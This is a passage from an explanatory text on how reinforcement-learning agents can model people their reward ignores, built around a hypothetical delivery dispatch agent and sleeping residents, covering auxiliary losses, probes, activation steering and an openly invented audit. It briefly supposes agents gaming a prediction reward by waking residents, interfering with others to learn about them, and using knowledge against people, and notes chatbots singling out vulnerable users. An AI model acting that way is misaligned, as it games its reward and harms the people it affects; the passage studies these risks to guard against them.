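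Their reconstruction loss also addresses the neglect of small objects. It adds the error on the worst pixel to the average error over all pixels. Suppose a lit window covers 4 of an image's 10,000 pixels and the network misses it, with an error of 1 on each of the 4. This raises the average error by only 0.0004, but the worst error is 1. The worst pixel could also belong to a flickering street lamp, so this term doesn't single out people.

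A fuller model did not reliably help with new goals. On a set of robot tasks with reward functions the agents had never trained on, ordinary MuZero succeeded 17.7% of the time and the version with reconstruction 18.5%. On a smaller set, they succeeded 26.5% and 25.0% of the time, respectively. Anand and colleagues suggest that data collected for the old tasks may not produce a model accurate enough for different ones. A dispatch agent could likewise keep residents in its model and still do badly when the firm first asks it to avoid waking them.

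Some newer systems reconstruct only part of the image. *StarWM* (2026) uses learned attention to select things the agent can control or predict, without using task reward. A person whom a scooter can wake might be selected. However, the attention works on an 8 × 8 grid, which can be too coarse for tiny objects. Adding reward prediction fixes this problem, but presumably only for objects that help predict reward.

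### Rewarding an agent for predicting beliefs

Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to predict what other agents believe. In their game, two cooperating agents and an adversary move among two landmarks. One landmark is the target, but no agent is told which. Each agent has a set of units that represent its own beliefs, such as which landmark is the target, and these units are trained on the correct answers. The reward could not change these units, so learning to win could not distort the beliefs. The policy's other inputs are trained to contain no information about those beliefs, so the policy can get that information only from the units.

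Predicting the other agents' beliefs works differently, because its accuracy is part of the reward:

r = r_task + λr_tom

The reward r_tom is the negative of an agent's error in predicting others' beliefs. Oguntola and colleagues chose a reward over an auxiliary loss so that agents would also seek out situations in which others' beliefs are predictable. With this extra reward, the cooperating agents' average score rose from 2.21 to 2.76. These are preliminary results from one simple game.

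Rewarding the dispatch agent for correctly predicting which residents are asleep could backfire, because the agent could send a loud scooter down the street to wake everyone and then predict that they are all awake. An auxiliary loss gives the policy no such incentive, since it doesn't reward actions.

### A separate place for what reward ignores

*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate part of the representation for information that is irrelevant to reward. It starts with a pretrained world model whose encoder turns video frames into lists of numbers. It leaves the encoder unchanged and trains new networks to rewrite each list as four groups. The groups are shown here with examples for a dispatch agent whose reward doesn't count complaints.

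| | Used to predict reward | Not used to predict reward |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the agent's action | The courier's progress toward the customer | A resident whom the scooter can wake |
| Does not receive the action | A traffic light | The color of the sky |

Training combines two errors. The first is the error in reconstructing the encoder's original list from all four groups, which discourages the system from discarding information. The second is the error in predicting the reward from only the two groups in the left column, which encourages the system to put reward-relevant information there.

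Jha and colleagues tested the separation on two simulated tasks, catching a ball in a cup and turning an object with a finger. They rendered each episode twice, with the same movements and rewards but different backgrounds, and measured where the representation changed. The two reward-irrelevant groups accounted for 79% of the change in the cup task and 74% in the finger task. The corresponding half of the original encoder's list accounted for 44% and 46%, close to an even split.

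So the new representation keeps most of the background change out of the groups the reward predictor uses, though about a quarter still reaches them. The test is weaker evidence about residents, because the agent can't affect a background but a scooter can wake a resident, and the researchers did not test whether the groups that receive the action capture its effects. They also changed only things that don't affect reward, so the test doesn't show whether relevant information stays out of the irrelevant groups.

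A separate place in the model also doesn't give the agent a reason to use the information stored there, because the planner still picks the actions with the highest predicted reward. Once a system has sorted information this way, a designer can easily delete the part that is irrelevant to reward. Jha and colleagues describe an earlier method, Denoised MDPs, that keeps only information that is both controllable and relevant to reward.

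### What a successful probe establishes

The firm has to check the result whichever method it uses. Shi and colleagues distinguish six kinds of claims about a feature, each needing its own evidence. The examples apply them to the feature "someone on this street is asleep".

| Claim | What it means for the dispatch agent |
|---|---|
| Representation | Some method predicts sleep better with the activations than without them |
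| Accessibility | A stated kind of probe reads sleep with a stated accuracy |
| Identification | The auditor has found the direction in which the network stores sleep |
| Functional substitution | Replacing the activations with a reconstruction leaves the agent's behavior unchanged |
| Causal use | Changing the information about sleep changes the routes in the expected way |
| Mechanistic explanation | An account of the computation predicts the results of new changes |

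A probe can support only the claims in the first two rows. Probes can read many properties of the inputs even from an untrained network. In a chess study that Shi and colleagues discuss, probes on a randomly initialized network scored 0.89 out of 1 at detecting castling rights, because these correlate with the move number and the form of the game record. A probe for sleep could similarly do well by reading the time of day.

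A clear signal may also have little effect on the network's output. Researchers found that language models of different sizes contain single neurons that detect French text. Switching off such a neuron raised the error on French text by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

A failed linear probe is particularly weak evidence that a network lacks a fact when two facts share a dimension. Shi and colleagues calculate that if a network stores two independent yes-or-no facts in opposite directions along that dimension, a linear probe can explain at most half of the variation in each, while a simple nonlinear probe gets close to perfect as the facts become rarer.

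Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) show in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* how to get evidence that an agent uses the information a probe finds. They studied an agent that had learned from reward to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes that received only the raw board.

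The researchers then built levels with a short and a long solution. They tried to make the agent take the long one by adding the probes' learned directions to its activations.

| Layer changed | Agent took the longer path: probe's direction / random direction | Agent pushed the box the longer way: probe's direction / random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% / 33.7% | 56.2% / 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% / 29.8% | 72.7% / 30.9% |
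| 3 | 98.8% / 27.8% | 80.6% / 4.1% |

The comparison with random directions matters because they often worked too. Their success rates varied widely, so an auditor who tried only one random direction could get a very misleading baseline.

### An audit of the dispatch agent

Suppose the delivery firm builds its agent on a language model so that it can follow instructions, and trains it on the auxiliary task of predicting whether residents are asleep. An auditor wants to know whether the agent represents sleeping residents and uses that information. All the results below are invented.

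The auditor first collects deliveries with records of who was asleep, either from a simulator or from consenting households. In half of the sample, the courier passes a sleeper. Without this balance, a probe that always output "awake" could be 99% accurate. The auditor also makes a second sample of pairs of deliveries matched by hour and type of street, including some past night-shift workers asleep at noon.

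| What the probe receives | Accuracy, unmatched sample | Accuracy, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's activations | 91% | 78% |
| The agent's raw inputs | 90% | 60% |
| An untrained network's activations | 88% | 58% |
| The agent's activations, with random labels in training | 50% | 50% |

The 91% is hardly better than the controls, because all the probes can distinguish day from night. The matched pairs give better evidence, and in them training has made sleep easier to read than it was in the inputs. Repeating the probe on copies of the agent saved earlier in training would show whether this information is growing or fading.

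Next, the auditor selects deliveries that pass awake people and adds the probe's "asleep" direction to the activations. For comparison, the auditor also tries many random directions of the same length.

| Change to the activations | Couriers told to walk, usual instructions | Couriers told to walk, instructed to let people sleep |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 12% |
| Random directions | 4% | 14% |
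| "Asleep" direction | 4% | 71% |

The agent seems to keep the information without using it under its usual instructions, but the same information changes what it does when the instructions make sleep relevant. Testing only the usual instructions would have made the agent look unable to use the information. The direction of the effect also matters, because if adding "asleep" made the agent send more scooters, it would be using the information against residents.

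The last test changes the street rather than the activations. The auditor tells the agent to let people sleep and gives it the same delivery twice, once with a resident asleep and once with everyone awake. A considerate agent should choose differently in the two cases, while one that always walks has learned a blanket rule. The tests should include streets the agent didn't see in training and residents who never complain. If the agent fails, the auditor can repeat the test and give it a list of who is asleep. Passing with the list suggests that the agent lacked the information or couldn't use what it had, while failing again suggests that it can't plan a quiet route.

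A clean record in such tests is stronger evidence when there are more tests. If couriers wake nobody on 300 independent passes, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate of waking someone is below about 1%. This bound applies only to passes like those tested, just as each certificate from Lu and colleagues applies only to a single transition.

### The cost in capacity

Auxiliary predictions compete with the main task for model capacity. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) argues that using capacity on the background makes a model worse at reconstructing the few regions that determine the controller's actions.

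The earlier rate-distortion example shows how the weight λ sets this trade-off. The agent has 3.64 bits to divide among customers, couriers and residents. Suppose complaints no longer count, and the firm adds a prediction of how lightly residents are sleeping, a quantity with a variance of 1 before weighting.

| Weight on the prediction | Bits for customers | Bits for couriers | Bits for residents | Error for customers, and for couriers |
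|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 or less | 2.32 | 1.32 | 0 | 0.040 |
| 0.05 | 2.27 | 1.27 | 0.11 | 0.043 |
| 0.25 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.074 |

A small weight doesn't help, while a large one nearly doubles the errors that reduce the firm's reward. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes that developers have to tune this balance. A firm that tuned the weight only for high ratings might well set it to zero.

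Keeping a party in the model takes less away from the main task if the network has spare capacity, and an auxiliary task can even help the main one. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the extra predictions increased computing time by 7.82% and slowed learning at first, but the agents ended up better at both games. Those predictions were about teammates who helped earn the reward, so a firm should not count on the same benefit from modeling residents.

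### Knowledge that can serve either purpose

A better model of people also makes it easier to exploit them. When Oguntola and colleagues gave the reward for predicting beliefs to the adversary instead, the adversary's average score improved from −15.17 to −14.01, and the cooperating agents' average fell from 2.21 to 1.64.

In *Interactive Agent Modeling by Learning to Probe*, Shu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) gave an agent no task except to learn about another agent. It earned reward whenever the other agent's behavior changed its estimate of that agent's mind, so it learned to interfere, for instance by moving a piece of wall to see which way the other would go. The resulting model improved performance in both collaboration and competition. A dispatch agent trained this way might disturb residents just to see how they react.

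Collecting the labels is risky because the firm has to record when people sleep to train the head on who is asleep, and a burglar could use that record as easily as a courier trying not to wake them. Auxiliary prediction by itself also doesn't determine how the agent uses what it learns. Some chatbots, for example, single out vulnerable users. A considerate reward would give the agent a reason to use the knowledge in residents' favor.

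### Parties the auditor does not think of

A probe can find only what an auditor has named and labeled, so the dispatch agent could pass every test about sleepers while its scooters block the sidewalk for people in wheelchairs.

Methods that need no labels can widen the search, but they tend to find common features. One such method, the sparse autoencoder, learns a long list of directions and describes each activation as a combination of a few of them. Shi and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known directions, some much more frequent than others. Two common types accounted for 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. Such a search is therefore likely to miss a party who rarely appears.

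*Escaping Local Views* (2026) describes agents that learn concepts without labels while playing a combat scenario from the game StarCraft II. The researchers inferred each concept's meaning from the parts of the observation it helped to reconstruct, such as individual enemies or teammates. They then switched concepts on or off and found that some affected behavior much more than others. An auditor could use this approach to discover a party that nobody had listed, but only if the party appears in the agent's observations. To find parties that don't appear there, the firm would have to look beyond the network, for example by asking people along its routes how the deliveries affect them.
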